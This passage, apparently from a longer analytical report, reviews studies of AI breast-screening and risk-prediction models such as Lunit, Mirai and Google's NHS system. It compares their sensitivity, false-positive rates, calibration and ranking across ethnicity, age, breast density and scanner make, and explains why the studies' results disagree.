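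Nguyen and colleagues could not measure sensitivity because their sample contained no cancers, so their result has two possible explanations. The system may score Black women's mammograms higher whether or not they have cancer. It would then also find more of their cancers, and a different threshold could even out the errors. Or the system may be worse at distinguishing healthy Black women from those with cancer, which a different threshold can't fix.

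The system also gave each woman a risk score, its estimate of her chance of developing cancer within a year. The odds of a "false positive" risk score were 1.5 times as high for Black women as for White women, and 2.8 times as high for women with extremely dense breasts as for women with fatty ones. These figures are harder to interpret. Dense tissue raises the risk of cancer, so an accurate model would flag more women with dense breasts, most of whom would stay healthy. Only a calibration check on a sample that includes cancers could show whether the scores were too high.

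The pattern for ethnicity did not recur in a much larger test at Emory University in Atlanta. *Subgroup Performance of a Commercial Digital Breast Tomosynthesis Model* (Brown-Mulry, Isaac and colleagues, 2025) tested a different product, Lunit INSIGHT DBT, on about 163,000 screening examinations of 59,358 women in the EMBED dataset. At the developer's threshold, the product wrongly flagged 7% of healthy examinations among Black women, 7% among White women and 8% among Asian women. An odds ratio of 1.5 would have put Black women at about 10%. With nearly 75,000 healthy examinations of Black women, the margin of error is about 0.2 points, so the Emory test rules out a gap of that size for this product. The small difference for Asian women is in the opposite direction from the one at Duke.

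A third American result is closer to Duke's. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* covers women with previous breast surgery or a marker clip in the breast from an earlier biopsy. According to rates calculated from its counts of false alarms and correct all-clears, the tool wrongly flagged 6.1% of White women and 9.8% of all others in the clip group, and 6.5% and 8.6% in the surgery group. These rates are unadjusted, and the women with false alarms were about four years older on average than those without.

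### Missed cancers at Emory

The Emory data included 1,368 cancers that screening had found, so Brown-Mulry and colleagues could measure sensitivity as well. The table gives their results for the main groups. Breast density runs from A (least dense) to D (most dense).

| Group | Cancers | Sensitivity (95% interval) | False positive rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 653 | 71% (67–74) | 7% | 0.91 |
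| White | 619 | 77% (73–80) | 7% | 0.92 |
| Asian | 61 | 69% (57–81) | 8% | 0.88 |
| Hispanic | 27 | 70% (52–87) | 7% | 0.87 |
| Under 50 | 182 | 71% (64–77) | 5% | 0.93 |
| 50 to 75 | 998 | 72% (69–75) | 7% | 0.91 |
| 75 and over | 188 | 81% (76–87) | 12% | 0.91 |
| Density A | 100 | 73% (64–82) | 5% | 0.95 |
| Density B | 633 | 77% (74–80) | 8% | 0.92 |
| Density C | 568 | 71% (67–74) | 7% | 0.90 |
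| Density D | 51 | 62% (49–76) | 7% | 0.87 |

Brown-Mulry and colleagues conclude that performance was robust across race, ethnicity and age. The AUCs for Black and White women support this, but the system missed 29% of cancers in Black women and 23% in White women. The confidence intervals for the two miss rates overlap slightly, but a standard test of the difference, based on the published percentages, gives a p-value of about 0.01, or 0.04 if rounding hid as much of the overlap as possible. Neither value would remain significant after correction for five or more comparisons, so the gap warrants further study but is not an established disparity.

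Differences in cancer type alone are unlikely to explain the gap. The system found 83% of invasive cancers but 55% of non-invasive ones, in which the abnormal cells have not spread into surrounding tissue. The share of non-invasive cancers would have to differ by about 21 points between two groups to produce a 6-point gap. Across all women at Emory, 33% of cancers were non-invasive.

The system's AUC was similar at every age, but it wrongly flagged 12% of healthy examinations among women aged 75 and over, compared with 5% among women under 50. It also found a larger share of the cancers in older women. Using one threshold for all ages therefore amounts to a more cautious policy for older women, which they may or may not want.

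Black patients made up 4% of the system's training data and White patients 85%, yet the AUC was nearly the same for both groups at Emory. This is evidence that a small share of the training data does not by itself make a model rank a group's mammograms badly. Even so small a share would be about 6,400 of the roughly 160,000 training examinations, if the 4% holds for examinations as well as patients.

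Lunit helped fund the Emory test, and three of its thirteen authors worked at Lunit. Nearly all the images came from one manufacturer's machines. The measured sensitivity also counts only cancers that Emory's radiologists had found at screening, so it can't show whether the system would have caught cancers that the radiologists missed more often in one group.

Academic models trained on EMBED have much more alarming results, mostly because of the choice of measure. Huang and colleagues trained two standard image classifiers to tell cancers from benign findings. The better one, ResNet-50, correctly classified 80.5% of images from non-Hispanic women but only 68.8% of those from Hispanic women. Huang and colleagues attribute the gap to the small number of Hispanic women in the training data.

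A rule that called every image benign would produce much the same accuracy gap, because 77.3% of the images Huang and colleagues selected from non-Hispanic women were benign, compared with 68.0% of those from Hispanic women. ResNet-50 beat this rule by about 3 points for non-Hispanic women and 1 point for Hispanic women. The second classifier scored 77.4% and 64.1%, roughly what the rule would score, and received a perfect equalized-odds score of 1.0. A model that gives every woman the same answer has identical error rates in every group, so Huang and colleagues rightly call this score meaningless. The test set also had only about 64 images from Hispanic women, so the interval around ResNet-50's 68.8% accuracy for them runs from 57% to 79%, even before allowing for several images of the same woman.

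### Screening in Britain

British tests mostly compare a model, or a workflow that includes one, with the human readers who originally examined the same mammograms. The largest is ARIES, reported in *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results*. It used 306,839 mammograms taken between 2017 and 2021 at centres in Gateshead, Devon and north London. Only the London centre supplied ethnicity data, which was missing for 17% of its mammograms.

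ARIES simulated two ways of using a commercial model. In the first, the model replaced the second reader whenever it agreed with the first reader. In the second, it did so only when the model and the first reader would both have given the woman a normal result. All other cases kept the usual double reading, using the second reader's recorded opinion. The table shows results for the first arrangement.

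| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | Two human readers | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| White | 9.9 | 9.6 |
| Non-White | 8.0 | 7.9 |
| Under 60 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| 60 and over | 10.2 | 10.0 |
| Density A or B | 7.6 | 7.5 |
| Density C or D | 8.9 | 8.8 |

The results for every group passed a test that allowed a relative shortfall of up to 5%. Based on the unrounded differences, the simulated service found about 2.4% fewer cancers in White women and 1.5% fewer in non-White women. PPV rose in every group.

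The study design makes a new gap between groups hard to detect. The simulation kept the first reader's opinion in every case, and the second reader's whenever the first reader and the model disagreed. A detected cancer could therefore be lost only if the model and the first reader had both missed it. The simulation could not detect additional cancers, because a woman whom the human readers had not recalled never had the tests that would have found her cancer at that visit.

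The cancer detection rate is also a weak measure of fairness between groups. The lower rate in non-White women (8.0 per 1,000, compared with 9.9 in White women) could mean that they had less cancer or that screening missed more of it. Telling these apart requires data on interval cancers, but ARIES had only 379, or 1.2 per 1,000 mammograms, compared with a usual English figure of about 3 per 1,000. The report acknowledges that follow-up was too short for the later years. On its own, the model flagged 41% of these interval cancers, with a range of 33% to 47% across centres and groups.

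The "non-White" group combines 33,505 mammograms from Asian women, 19,273 from Black women and 12,282 from women of mixed or other ethnicity. A model that did worse for Black women and better for Asian women could still have acceptable results for the combined group. At the group's average detection rate, there would have been about 270 cancers among Asian women and 155 among Black women, enough for rough separate results. Several authors worked for Kheiron Medical Technologies or DeepHealth, the companies behind the model.

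Google's NHS study provides stronger evidence on missed cancers because Kelly and colleagues followed women for 39 months. In its retrospective phase, they compared the system with the first human reader on mammograms from 115,973 women at five screening services, including 2,001 women with cancer. The system's sensitivity was 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the reader, but the system wrongly flagged 5.7% of healthy women, compared with 4.8% for the reader.

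The comparison by age, deprivation, ethnicity and breast density showed no notable disadvantage. The system's advantage in sensitivity was largest in women over 65. Among women attending for the first time, it would have recalled 7.1%, while the first reader recalled 11.8%. Its specificity was also better than the reader's at ages 50 to 54, when most women in England have their first screen, so the recall and specificity results probably cover many of the same women.

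Women of mixed ethnicity were the only group besides the most deprived tenth of women to fail the 5-point margin on sensitivity. The system's sensitivity was 4.8 points lower than the reader's in this group, a difference of one cancer out of 21.

Kelly and colleagues also checked calibration and found that the system somewhat overestimated the likelihood of cancer in Asian women and in women aged 50 to 59. The effect was clearest at thresholds above those the study used, so a service that picked a higher threshold to recall fewer women would see larger differences between the groups.

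To confirm that the women classed as healthy did not have cancer, the researchers replaced most women who had no later screening visit with similar women who did. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that this may have removed underserved women who could not attend regularly. A cancer missed in these women is likely to go longest before another screening could detect it.

Warren and colleagues tested the same system as a replacement for the second reader, with human readers arbitrating the results. The 45,602 women they included came from two of the five services in the larger study, so the two papers are not independent evidence. After arbitration, sensitivity was 49.2% with the system and 48.0% with two human readers. The researchers saw no notable difference between the arrangements in any subgroup, but 25 of the 29 subgroups had fewer than 300 cancers.

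The sample included 6,264 Asian and 4,104 Black women, or about 99 and 65 cancers at the overall cancer rate. With 65 cancers, a sensitivity of 48% has a margin of error of 12 points either way, so a comparison between groups could miss a large disparity.

Sensitivity was lower with the system in two subgroups. Among women scanned on Siemens machines, it was 5.7 points lower, a difference of only two cancers out of 35. A plausible cause is that Siemens machines supplied 0.9% of the system's training images, although they make up 16% of the machines in NHS screening. Among women with no specified ethnicity, sensitivity was 6.0 points lower, or five cancers out of 83. This group had 3,456 women, nearly as many as the Black group. If many of them belonged to one ethnic minority, the published result for that minority would leave out a large part of its women.

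### Breast density

Dense tissue can hide tumours, causing false negatives, and its texture can resemble a tumour, causing false positives. In *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, Woo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to tell normal patches from potentially abnormal ones, using small patches cut from EMBED mammograms. It reached an AUC of 0.975 on 13,390 test patches. Density raised the risk of a false positive by a factor of 1.9 for grade C and 2.5 for grade D.

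Race and age also predicted false positives when Woo and colleagues considered each feature separately, but neither remained significant once they put all the features into one statistical model. This suggests that some racial gaps in false positives reflect differences in breast density or other image features. However, the study tested an academic model on a narrow task. A patch marked "abnormal" need not contain cancer, and going from single patches to a decision about a woman can add errors. The model was slightly more likely to miss abnormalities in White women than in others (a risk ratio of 1.2, at the edge of significance), whereas Lunit's product showed the opposite pattern for cancers in the same dataset.

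Density affects missed cancers more than the Emory table suggests, because Brown-Mulry and colleagues left interval cancers out of the sensitivity calculation. Of the 104 interval cancers with a recorded density, 78 (75%) were in dense breasts (grades C and D), compared with 46% of cancers found at screening. The system flagged 31% of all interval cancers. If it flagged that share at every density, including interval cancers would leave sensitivity at 73% for grade A but lower it from 71% to 67% for grade C and from 62% to 58% for grade D.

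Norwegian evidence from August 2026 shows a similar pattern. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI performs well in breast screening, but density complicates the picture* describes a study in which Marthe Larsen and colleagues ran the commercial system Transpara on 200,000 mammograms from Norway's national programme. There were 1,235 cancers found at screening and 368 interval cancers. The AUC fell from 0.955 in the least dense breasts to 0.857 in the densest, but the differences between density groups were not significant when the researchers counted only cancers found at screening.

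The change in the mix of cancers could explain much of this. If the healthy women are the same in both comparisons, the overall AUC is a weighted average:

AUC = share found at screening × AUC for those + share of interval cancers × AUC for those

Interval cancers rose from 0.5 per 1,000 examinations in the least dense group to 3.1 in the densest. If screening found 6 cancers per 1,000 at every density, close to the study's average, interval cancers would make up 8% of all cancers in the least dense group and 34% in the densest. If the system also had an AUC of 0.98 for cancers found at screening and 0.75 for interval cancers at every density, both invented values, its overall AUC would fall from 0.96 to 0.90. This drop of 0.06 compares with the 0.098 that Larsen and colleagues measured. A system can therefore have a much lower AUC in dense breasts without ranking either kind of cancer worse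 there.

DenseBreast-info's *Reduced AI Performance in Dense Breasts* (2026) reports that between 33% and 41% of women with interval cancers, depending on breast density, had received the highest risk score of 10. DenseBreast-info, a patient-information organisation, infers that such a system could cut interval cancers by at least that much. That minimum is too optimistic, because a flag helps only if the readers act on it. In the London arbitration test, the system or the first reader had flagged 32% of interval cancers, but the arbitrating readers overruled most of those flags and recalled only 9%.

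Two studies that report results for "dense breasts" may have sorted similar women differently. Transpara put 6.7% of the Norwegian examinations on Hologic machines in the densest group, but only 3.3% of those on Siemens machines. The machines may not be the cause, because women scanned on Hologic machines more often lived in cities. In 18.5% of examinations, a woman's left and right breasts fell into different density groups.

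The Korean test, *Screening mammography performance according to breast density*, is weaker evidence on density because it included only 143 cancers, an average of 36 for each of the four density grades. It used Lunit software with a 10% cut-off, the same as at Emory, on first mammograms from 89,855 women with an average age of 43.5.

### Why the results disagree

The tests differ in what they compare, whom they count as having cancer and how they set the threshold.

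| Test | Cancers counted | Threshold | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | None | Developer's | Other groups of women |
| Brown-Mulry and colleagues | Found at screening | Developer's | Other groups of women |
| ARIES | Found at screening, some interval cancers | Fixed before the test | Two human readers |
| Kelly and colleagues | Found within 39 months | Set for each service | First human reader |
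| Warren and colleagues | Found within 39 months | Set for each centre | Two human readers after arbitration |

The last column explains much of the apparent conflict between American and British findings. A model with the same disparities as human readers appears fair when compared with them, but not when its own results are compared between groups.

Healthy older women tend to have higher scores than healthy younger women, so the false positive rate depends on the ages of the women used to set the threshold. *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, a Swedish study, found that three systems all performed better in women over 70 than in women aged 40 to 49. When the researchers chose the threshold using only women in their forties and applied it to the whole population, the false positive rate rose by 130% to 232%. The difference in scores would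 also explain the extra false alarms among older women at Duke and Emory, and choosing a threshold on a younger population would add to them.

The results also depend on which women count as healthy. At Emory, the system flagged 6.5% of examinations that radiologists had passed as normal, 9.6% of those recalled and then cleared with more imaging, and 19% of those that led to a benign biopsy. If radiologists recall more healthy women in one group, the model will also have more false alarms in that group when the sample includes the recalled women. The gap will be smaller if the sample leaves them out.

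Small numbers of cancers explain many of the remaining differences. Kelly and colleagues estimate that a test needs 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers in each group, or 10,000 to 15,000 examinations, to keep the margin of error within 5 points. A non-inferiority test against a human reader can need about 470 cancers, but few of the ethnic groups in these studies reach even 150. Emory had 61 cancers among Asian women and 27 among Hispanic women. Warren and colleagues conclude that researchers need both representative datasets and datasets with extra women from smaller groups.

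Pooling the cancers from several studies would also help, but nobody has yet done this for mammography by ethnic group in a way that settles the question. In *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in the Diagnostic Performance of AI Systems*, Ojukwu, Mamah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 27 American studies and concluded that several showed worse performance for Black and Hispanic patients. They described the studies without combining the numbers. Only one of the 27 is specifically about breast imaging, and it concerns ultrasound. The review omits the Duke and Emory tests but includes studies of sepsis prediction and of waiting times in children's emergency care, although its own criteria exclude non-imaging systems and studies of children alone. Its conclusion about racial disparities therefore draws mainly on chest X-rays, eye images and hospital records, and adds little to the findings of the mammography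 tests.

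## Results when a model is used in another hospital or country

Most of the mammogram tests so far compared groups of women within one screening population. Testing a finished model in another hospital or country changes the women, the machines, the screening interval and the records all at once. Researchers have done this most often with Mirai, which predicts breast cancer risk up to five years ahead from the four standard mammogram images. Its developers trained it on about 210,000 mammograms taken on Hologic machines at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston. They made it free for research, so other teams can test it on their own patients.

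### Mirai at seven hospitals

Adam Yala of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and colleagues ran Mirai on 128,793 mammograms from 62,185 women at seven hospitals in five countries, according to The ASCO Post's *AI-Based Breast Cancer Risk Model*.

| Hospital | Mammograms | Followed by cancer within five years | C-index (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts General, US | 25,855 | 588 (2.3%) | 0.75 (0.72–0.78) |
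| Novant, US | 14,157 | 235 (1.7%) | 0.75 (0.70–0.80) |
| Emory, US | 44,008 | 1,003 (2.3%) | 0.77 (0.75–0.79) |
| Maccabi-Assuta, Israel | 6,189 | 186 (3.0%) | 0.77 (0.73–0.81) |
| Karolinska, Sweden | 19,328 | 1,413 (7.3%) | 0.81 (0.79–0.82) |
| Chang Gung, Taiwan | 13,356 | 244 (1.8%) | 0.79 (0.76–0.83) |
| Barretos, Brazil | 5,900 | 146 (2.5%) | 0.84 (0.81–0.88) |

Mirai's training data came from Massachusetts General, so only the other six hospitals count as external validation. Mirai ranked women by risk at least as well at all six as at Massachusetts General, with five-year AUCs from 0.75 to 0.82 across the seven hospitals. Tyrer-Cuzick, an older model that relies mainly on a questionnaire, had a five-year AUC of 0.62 at Massachusetts General.

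The C-index depends on how hard a particular group of women is to rank, as well as on the model. It rises if more of the cancers are already visible on the mammogram, or if the women vary more in age and risk. Mirai's C-index of 0.84 in Barretos therefore doesn't mean that the model suits Brazilian women better than women in Boston. The five-year cancer rate in the Swedish sample was 7.3%, about three times the rate in Boston, so the researchers probably included extra women with cancer on purpose. That doesn't change the C-index by itself, but the choice of which healthy women to compare them with can.

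At Emory, Yala and colleagues compared Black and White patients using the same threshold. Sensitivity was 33.9% for Black patients and 40.0% for White patients, and specificity was 90.7% and 91.9%, respectively. Both sensitivities are low because the threshold flagged only about one woman in ten and the cancers could be diagnosed up to five years later. The ASCO Post calls the results similar, but missed cancers and false positives were both more common in Black patients. A lower threshold for Black patients could raise their sensitivity to 40%, but it would also widen the gap in false positives. Black patients already had 12 more false positives per 1,000 healthy women than White patients.

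The evidence for the sensitivity gap is borderline. A standard test would give a p-value of about 0.05 if the 1,003 mammograms followed by cancer were split evenly between Black and White patients, and the evidence is weaker than that because some women contributed several mammograms. However, Brown-Mulry and colleagues found a gap of the same size and direction at Emory with a different product. The two evaluations may include some of the same patients, so the cause could lie in Emory's cancers or records rather than in either model.

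### Lower scores in Chicago and Monterrey

Researchers at the University of Chicago tested Mirai on 6,435 mammograms from 2,096 women in a hospital study that deliberately included many African American women, women with benign breast disease and women with BRCA mutations. The five-year AUC was only 0.65, and the one-year AUC was 0.71 (*External Evaluation of a Mammography-based Deep Learning Model for Predicting Breast Cancer*, 2023). The one-year AUC was 0.72 in women with non-dense breasts and 0.58 in women with dense breasts, but the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.10).

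The study's selection of high-risk women is a more likely reason for the low score than race. Healthy women with benign disease or a strong inherited risk may look more like women who are about to develop cancer, which makes the two groups harder to tell apart. Allegretto reports in *AI model uses diverse data to predict breast cancer* that the study included 910 Black and 853 White women and found no evidence that Mirai's performance differed by race or age.

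The Chicago team also tested Mirai after replacing the images of the breast that developed cancer with mirror images of the woman's other breast. The AUC fell to 0.51 for one-year predictions and 0.56 for five-year predictions, close to chance. Mirai therefore seems to detect early changes in the affected breast more than general traits of the woman. If so, its accuracy in a new place depends on how many early cancers are already present on the mammograms there, which depends on how often women are screened and how many cancers the readers miss.

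*Evaluation of Mirai on ChiMEC high-risk cohort* (Omoleye, Woodard and colleagues, 2025), a later summary of the same study, lists the lack of a calibration check as a limitation. Directly comparing predicted and observed cancers would not have been a valid check, because researchers in a case-control study choose how many women with cancer to include. The observed rate is therefore not the rate in any real population.

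In *Validation of the Mirai model for predicting breast cancer risk*, Avendano, Marino and colleagues (2024) tested Mirai on 3,110 women at a private breast centre in Monterrey, Mexico, 76 of whom developed cancer. The C-index was 0.63 (interval 0.56 to 0.69), but the number of cancers was almost exactly what Mirai predicted, with an observed-to-expected ratio of 0.99. The interval for that ratio is 0.78 to 1.25, so Mirai could be predicting anywhere from 28% too many cancers to 20% too few.

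Women whose scores were in the top tenth, above 0.029, developed cancer 2.68 times as often as the others and accounted for 18 of the 76 cancers among 323 women. Results differed between the two makes of scanner at the centre.

| | Hologic | IMS |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 2,425 | 685 |
| Cancers | 65 (2.7%) | 11 (1.6%) |
| C-index (95% interval) | 0.63 (0.55–0.70) | 0.55 (0.41–0.69) |
| O/E | 0.97 | 0.98 |
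| Score that marks the top tenth | 0.033 | 0.017 |
| Risk in the top tenth relative to the rest | 2.8 times | 1.55 times, not significant |

A service that used the Hologic threshold for everyone would flag far fewer than a tenth of the women scanned on IMS machines. It could avoid this by setting a separate threshold for each make. For the same reason, a clinic in *Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow* chose its Mirai threshold from 114,229 of its own earlier mammograms. But a new threshold doesn't improve how Mirai ranks women by risk, and on IMS images its ranking was little better than chance. That estimate is based on only 11 cancers, and its confidence interval is wide enough that the ranking could be as good as on Hologic images or worse than chance.

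The yearly AUCs that Avendano and colleagues report from Monterrey can't be right as labelled. The one-year AUC is 0.63, with an interval of 0.56 to 0.69, and the figures for every other year are nearly identical. Only 4 of the cancers appeared within a year, which would give an interval of roughly 0.34 to 0.92. The published interval is what 76 cancers would give, so the team probably compared each year's risk score with all the cancers, whenever they occurred.

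### Good calibration with weak ranking

A model can correctly predict how many women will develop cancer but be poor at identifying which ones. The table shows three invented models applied to the same 1,000 women, 24 of whom develop cancer.

| Model | Predicted risk | Cancers that occur | O/E | AUC | Cancers among the 100 women at highest predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.4% for everyone | 24 | 1 | 0.50 | 2.4 on average |
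| B | 1.2% for 500 women, 3.6% for 500 | 6 and 18 | 1 | 0.63 | 3.6 on average |
| C | 1% for 900 women, 15% for 100 | 9 and 15 | 1 | 0.77 | 15 |

All three models are perfectly calibrated, even within each band of predicted risk. Model A is useless for deciding whom to offer an MRI scan because it gives every woman the same predicted risk. Model B's C-index matches Mirai's in Monterrey, and Model C's matches Mirai's at Emory.

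The Monterrey scores may resemble Model B's. On the IMS machines, Mirai predicted about 11 cancers among 685 women, an average risk of 1.6%, yet only about a tenth of the women scored above 1.7%. For the average to be so close to the cutoff for the top tenth, either most scores were bunched together or a few were extremely high. Rescaling the scores to the local cancer rate before calculating O/E would produce the same pattern, but the researchers describe no such step.

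The exclusions also affect the O/E. Avendano and colleagues started with 13,028 screened women and kept fewer than a quarter. They excluded women under 40, those with incomplete images or a highly suspicious mammogram, and those without five years of follow-up. They cite missing follow-up as a reason for the small sample. The hospital's tumour registry may record a woman's cancer even if she never returns for screening, while a healthy woman who doesn't return drops out of the study.

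Suppose 6,000 women had an average predicted risk of 2.5%, so that Mirai expected 150 cancers, and the registry recorded 76. If only 3,034 of the women without a recorded cancer came back, the study would have 3,110 women, 78 expected cancers and an observed-to-expected ratio of 0.98. If every woman who left stayed healthy, the true ratio would be 0.51. If the women who left developed cancer as often as the rest and were treated elsewhere, 0.98 would be about right. The study's data can't show which ratio is closer to the truth.

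### Which cancers a test counts

Mirai ranked Mexican women less accurately (0.63) than women at the seven hospitals (0.75 to 0.84). The gap is smaller when recent cancer diagnoses are left out of the seven hospitals' results, for which Avendano and colleagues give a range of 0.69 to 0.78. Many cancers diagnosed soon after a mammogram are already visible on it, and these are the easiest to rank correctly. Almost none of the cancers in Monterrey were of this kind, so the lower range is the fairer comparison.

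In *Performance of breast cancer risk prediction algorithms across mammography systems*, Rothwell, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran Mirai and three commercial or industry models on 112,621 mammograms that NHS readers had passed as normal at two services in the east of England. Over the next five years, 1,225 cancers appeared. The best model had an AUC of 0.77 for interval cancers and 0.69 for cancers found at the next screen or later. Two of the other three models also did significantly worse on the later cancers.

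The four models had overall AUCs of 0.72, 0.70, 0.68 and 0.65. The companies took part on condition that the paper did not identify the models, so nobody outside the study knows which result is Mirai's. One service used Philips machines and the other GE. Three models did about equally well on both, but the fourth had an AUC of about 0.68 on GE images and 0.62 on Philips images. Fewer than 30% of the women had a recorded ethnicity, so Rothwell and colleagues did not compare ethnic groups. They also excluded 17% of the original mammograms, mostly for not having exactly the four standard views. Women with large breasts often need more than four.

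In *MamaDino*, Santeramo, Zubarev and Jug (2026) usefully separate the effect of testing a model at a new screening service from the effect of testing it on women whose risk is harder to predict. They trained MamaDino, a new risk model, on 53,883 women from four British screening services, then tested it and Mirai on other women from those services and on women from a fifth, Oxford. They matched each woman who developed cancer with healthy women of the same age, scanned on the same make of machine.

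| | Four services | Oxford | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MamaDino | 0.736 | 0.677 | −0.059 |
| Mirai | 0.713 | 0.676 | −0.037 |

MamaDino scored lower at Oxford than at the four services where it had trained. Mirai, which had trained at none of the five, also scored lower at Oxford, and its drop was more than half as large. That much of MamaDino's drop can't be due to testing it at a new service. The Oxford set was harder for both models, possibly because of its machines, since GE supplied about a third of the Oxford images but very few of those from the other four. The remaining drop of 0.022 is a better estimate of what MamaDino lost by moving, and it is small enough to be chance. The researchers compared ethnic groups only at the four services, because Oxford had hardly any ethnicity records.

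*Comparison of Mammography AI Algorithms with a Clinical Risk Model* also started with women whose 2016 screen at Kaiser Permanente, an American health system, showed no sign of cancer. Mirai's five-year AUC there was 0.67, according to the review *AI image analysis as the basis for risk-stratified screening*. The next table compares these tests with one from the Mayo Clinic in the American Midwest, reported in *Performance of clinical breast cancer risk prediction models* (2026).

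| Women tested | Cancers counted | Mirai's AUC or C-index |
|---|---|---|
| Seven hospitals, five countries | All within five years | 0.75 to 0.84 |
| Seven hospitals, five countries | Recent diagnoses left out | 0.69 to 0.78 |
| Mayo Clinic, US | New cancers within five years | 0.71 |
| Four British services | After a clear screen, up to the next one | 0.71 |
| Oxford | After a clear screen, up to the next one | 0.68 |
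| Kaiser Permanente, US | After a clear screen, within five years | 0.67 |
| Two services in eastern England | After a clear screen, within five years | Between 0.65 and 0.72 |
| Monterrey, Mexico | Few within a year of the screen | 0.63 |

Monterrey's result looks much less exceptional when compared with tests that count similar cancers. Its interval, 0.56 to 0.69, includes the results from Kaiser Permanente and Oxford. The test therefore doesn't show that Mirai ranks Mexican women less accurately than American or British women, though it can't rule out a real shortfall of several points. Avendano and colleagues also included women who had already had breast cancer, 14% of the sample, and women with implants, whom other teams usually exclude.

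### Models from St Louis and Sweden

In *Validation of a Dynamic Risk Prediction Model Incorporating Prior Mammograms*, Jiang, Bennett and Colditz (2025) tested their model on far more women than any single test of Mirai included. The model, which they trained on Black and White women at Washington University in St Louis, uses changes between a woman's current and earlier mammograms. They tested it on 206,929 women in the public screening programme of British Columbia, Canada, of whom 4,168 developed cancer, and excluded women diagnosed within six months of their first mammogram. The five-year AUC was 0.78.

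| Group | Women | Cancers during follow-up | AUC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 66,742 | 1,556 | 0.80 (0.78–0.82) |
| East Asian | 34,266 | 786 | 0.77 (0.75–0.79) |
| South Asian | 6,116 | 122 | 0.75 (0.71–0.79) |
| Indigenous | 1,946 | 39 | 0.77 (0.71–0.83) |
| Black | 521 | 10 | Not calculated |

Jiang and colleagues describe the performance as consistent and found no significant difference between White women and any other group. That description is a little generous, because a rough test based on the published intervals gives p-values of about 0.04 for East Asian women and 0.03 for South Asian women, although rounding in the published figures could push both above 0.05. The gaps are modest, and in the four groups large enough to analyse, the model ranks women far better than age alone, which has an overall AUC of 0.54. Clinics had not recorded race or ethnicity for about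 43% of the women.

Much of the model's advantage comes from the earlier mammograms. With only the current one, its AUC was 0.71, no better than Mirai's in several of the tests above. A woman who has recently moved to the country, or whose hospital deletes old images, would therefore get less accurate predictions. This probably didn't create a gap between groups in British Columbia, because women of different ethnicities came back for screening about equally often. A gap could appear in services where some groups attend less regularly.

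The model was also well calibrated in Canada. The team had matched its scores to American cancer rates, but when the Canadian women were divided into ten equal groups by predicted risk, predicted and observed risk agreed in every group. The model gave 9.0% of the women a predicted risk above 3%, a cut-off that American guidelines use for preventive drugs, and 4.9% of these women developed cancer.

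The 2025 test excluded Black women because there were too few of them. *Generalizability of an AI-based mammogram risk score (MRS) for breast cancer* (Jiang, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to more than 226,000 women in two North American cohorts. According to epocrates' summary for doctors, *AI mammogram risk scores outperform existing breast cancer tools* (2026), the score was about as strongly linked to cancer in Black, East Asian, South Asian and Indigenous women as in White women, and it was well calibrated in every group the team evaluated. If one of the two cohorts was from British Columbia, as seems likely from the numbers, nearly all the evidence on Black women would come from the other, much smaller cohort.

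Swedish models have also been tested on American women. In *External Validation of a Mammography-Derived AI-Based Risk Model*, Gastounioti, Eriksson and colleagues (2022) tested one in a U.S. screening cohort of White and Black women because they saw a need for more evidence on bias. A newer Swedish model predicts risk over ten years. Its developers tested it on 8,696 women, most of European ancestry, and on outside patients in Minnesota and Atlanta. epocrates reports that the 10% of women with the highest scores accounted for 33% of later cancers, compared with 20% to 24% for Mirai and two clinical models. The developers want the model tested in more diverse populations before it is used in clinics.

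Another option is to train on data from several countries from the start. AuntMinnieEurope's *Deep learning predicts breast cancer risk in multinational study* describes a model that a consortium built from mammograms at seven centres in the United States, Europe and South America. The consortium used federated learning, in which each hospital keeps its images and shares only model updates. It set aside 46,104 examinations from the US and Europe and 5,888 from South America for separate tests. If the South American centre also supplied training images, its test measures how well the model works at a hospital that contributed training data, and other South American hospitals would still need their own tests.

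### Questionnaire-based risk models

Before mammogram models, doctors estimated risk from a woman's answers about her age, family history, earlier biopsies and childbearing. The best-known tools are the Gail, Tyrer-Cuzick and Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium (BCSC) models. Such a model typically calculates how much a woman's answers raise or lower her risk, then multiplies the result by the cancer rate among women of her age. It can therefore misestimate risk in a new population where cancer is more or less common, even if the answers affect risk by the same amount there.

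*A systematic review and quality assessment of individualised breast cancer risk prediction* cites a study in which a version of the Gail model overestimated risk for foreign-born women and slightly underestimated it for US-born women. The ratio of expected to observed cancers was 1.52 for foreign-born women and 0.93 for US-born women, equivalent to O/E ratios of 0.66 and 1.08. At that ratio, foreign-born women with a predicted five-year risk of 1.8% would have an actual risk of about 1.2% on average. A common American definition of high risk starts at 1.67%, so the model would wrongly classify them as high risk.

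*Assessment of performance of the Gail model for predicting breast cancer risk* pooled 29 sets of results and found that the model predicted 116 cancers for every 100 that occurred. This average is of little use to any particular hospital because the model fits some populations much better than others. Nearly 99% of the variation between the results was not due to chance.

Differences between Black and White American women are smaller. *Validation of breast cancer risk models by race/ethnicity* compared several questionnaire and family-history models and found no significant difference in performance between the two groups. The models ranked women less well for HER2-positive and triple-negative tumours than for the common hormone-sensitive type. Triple-negative tumours lack oestrogen receptors, and tumours without those receptors were nearly twice as common in Black women as in White women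 in the Duke data that Huti and colleagues used. A model could therefore miss more of the Black women who will develop these cancers, even if its overall performance is similar in both groups.

*A Validated Risk Prediction Model for Breast Cancer* (2021) presents a questionnaire model built specifically for Black American women. It ranks them by risk about as accurately as the usual questionnaire models rank White women. Its developers consider it most useful for young Black women below screening age. Most of these women have never had a mammogram, which models like Mirai require.

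Where both are available, Mirai usually ranks women by risk better than clinical models do. At Kaiser Permanente, its AUC was 0.67, against 0.61 for the BCSC clinical model, which the review reporting these figures misidentifies as Tyrer-Cuzick. In the Mayo Clinic comparison, which included 12,308 women and 250 cancers (176 of them invasive), Mirai's C-index was 0.71, compared with 0.59 to 0.68 for the clinical models.

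The calibration results at the Mayo Clinic look contradictory at first.

| | O/E, all cancers | O/E, invasive cancers only |
|---|---|---|
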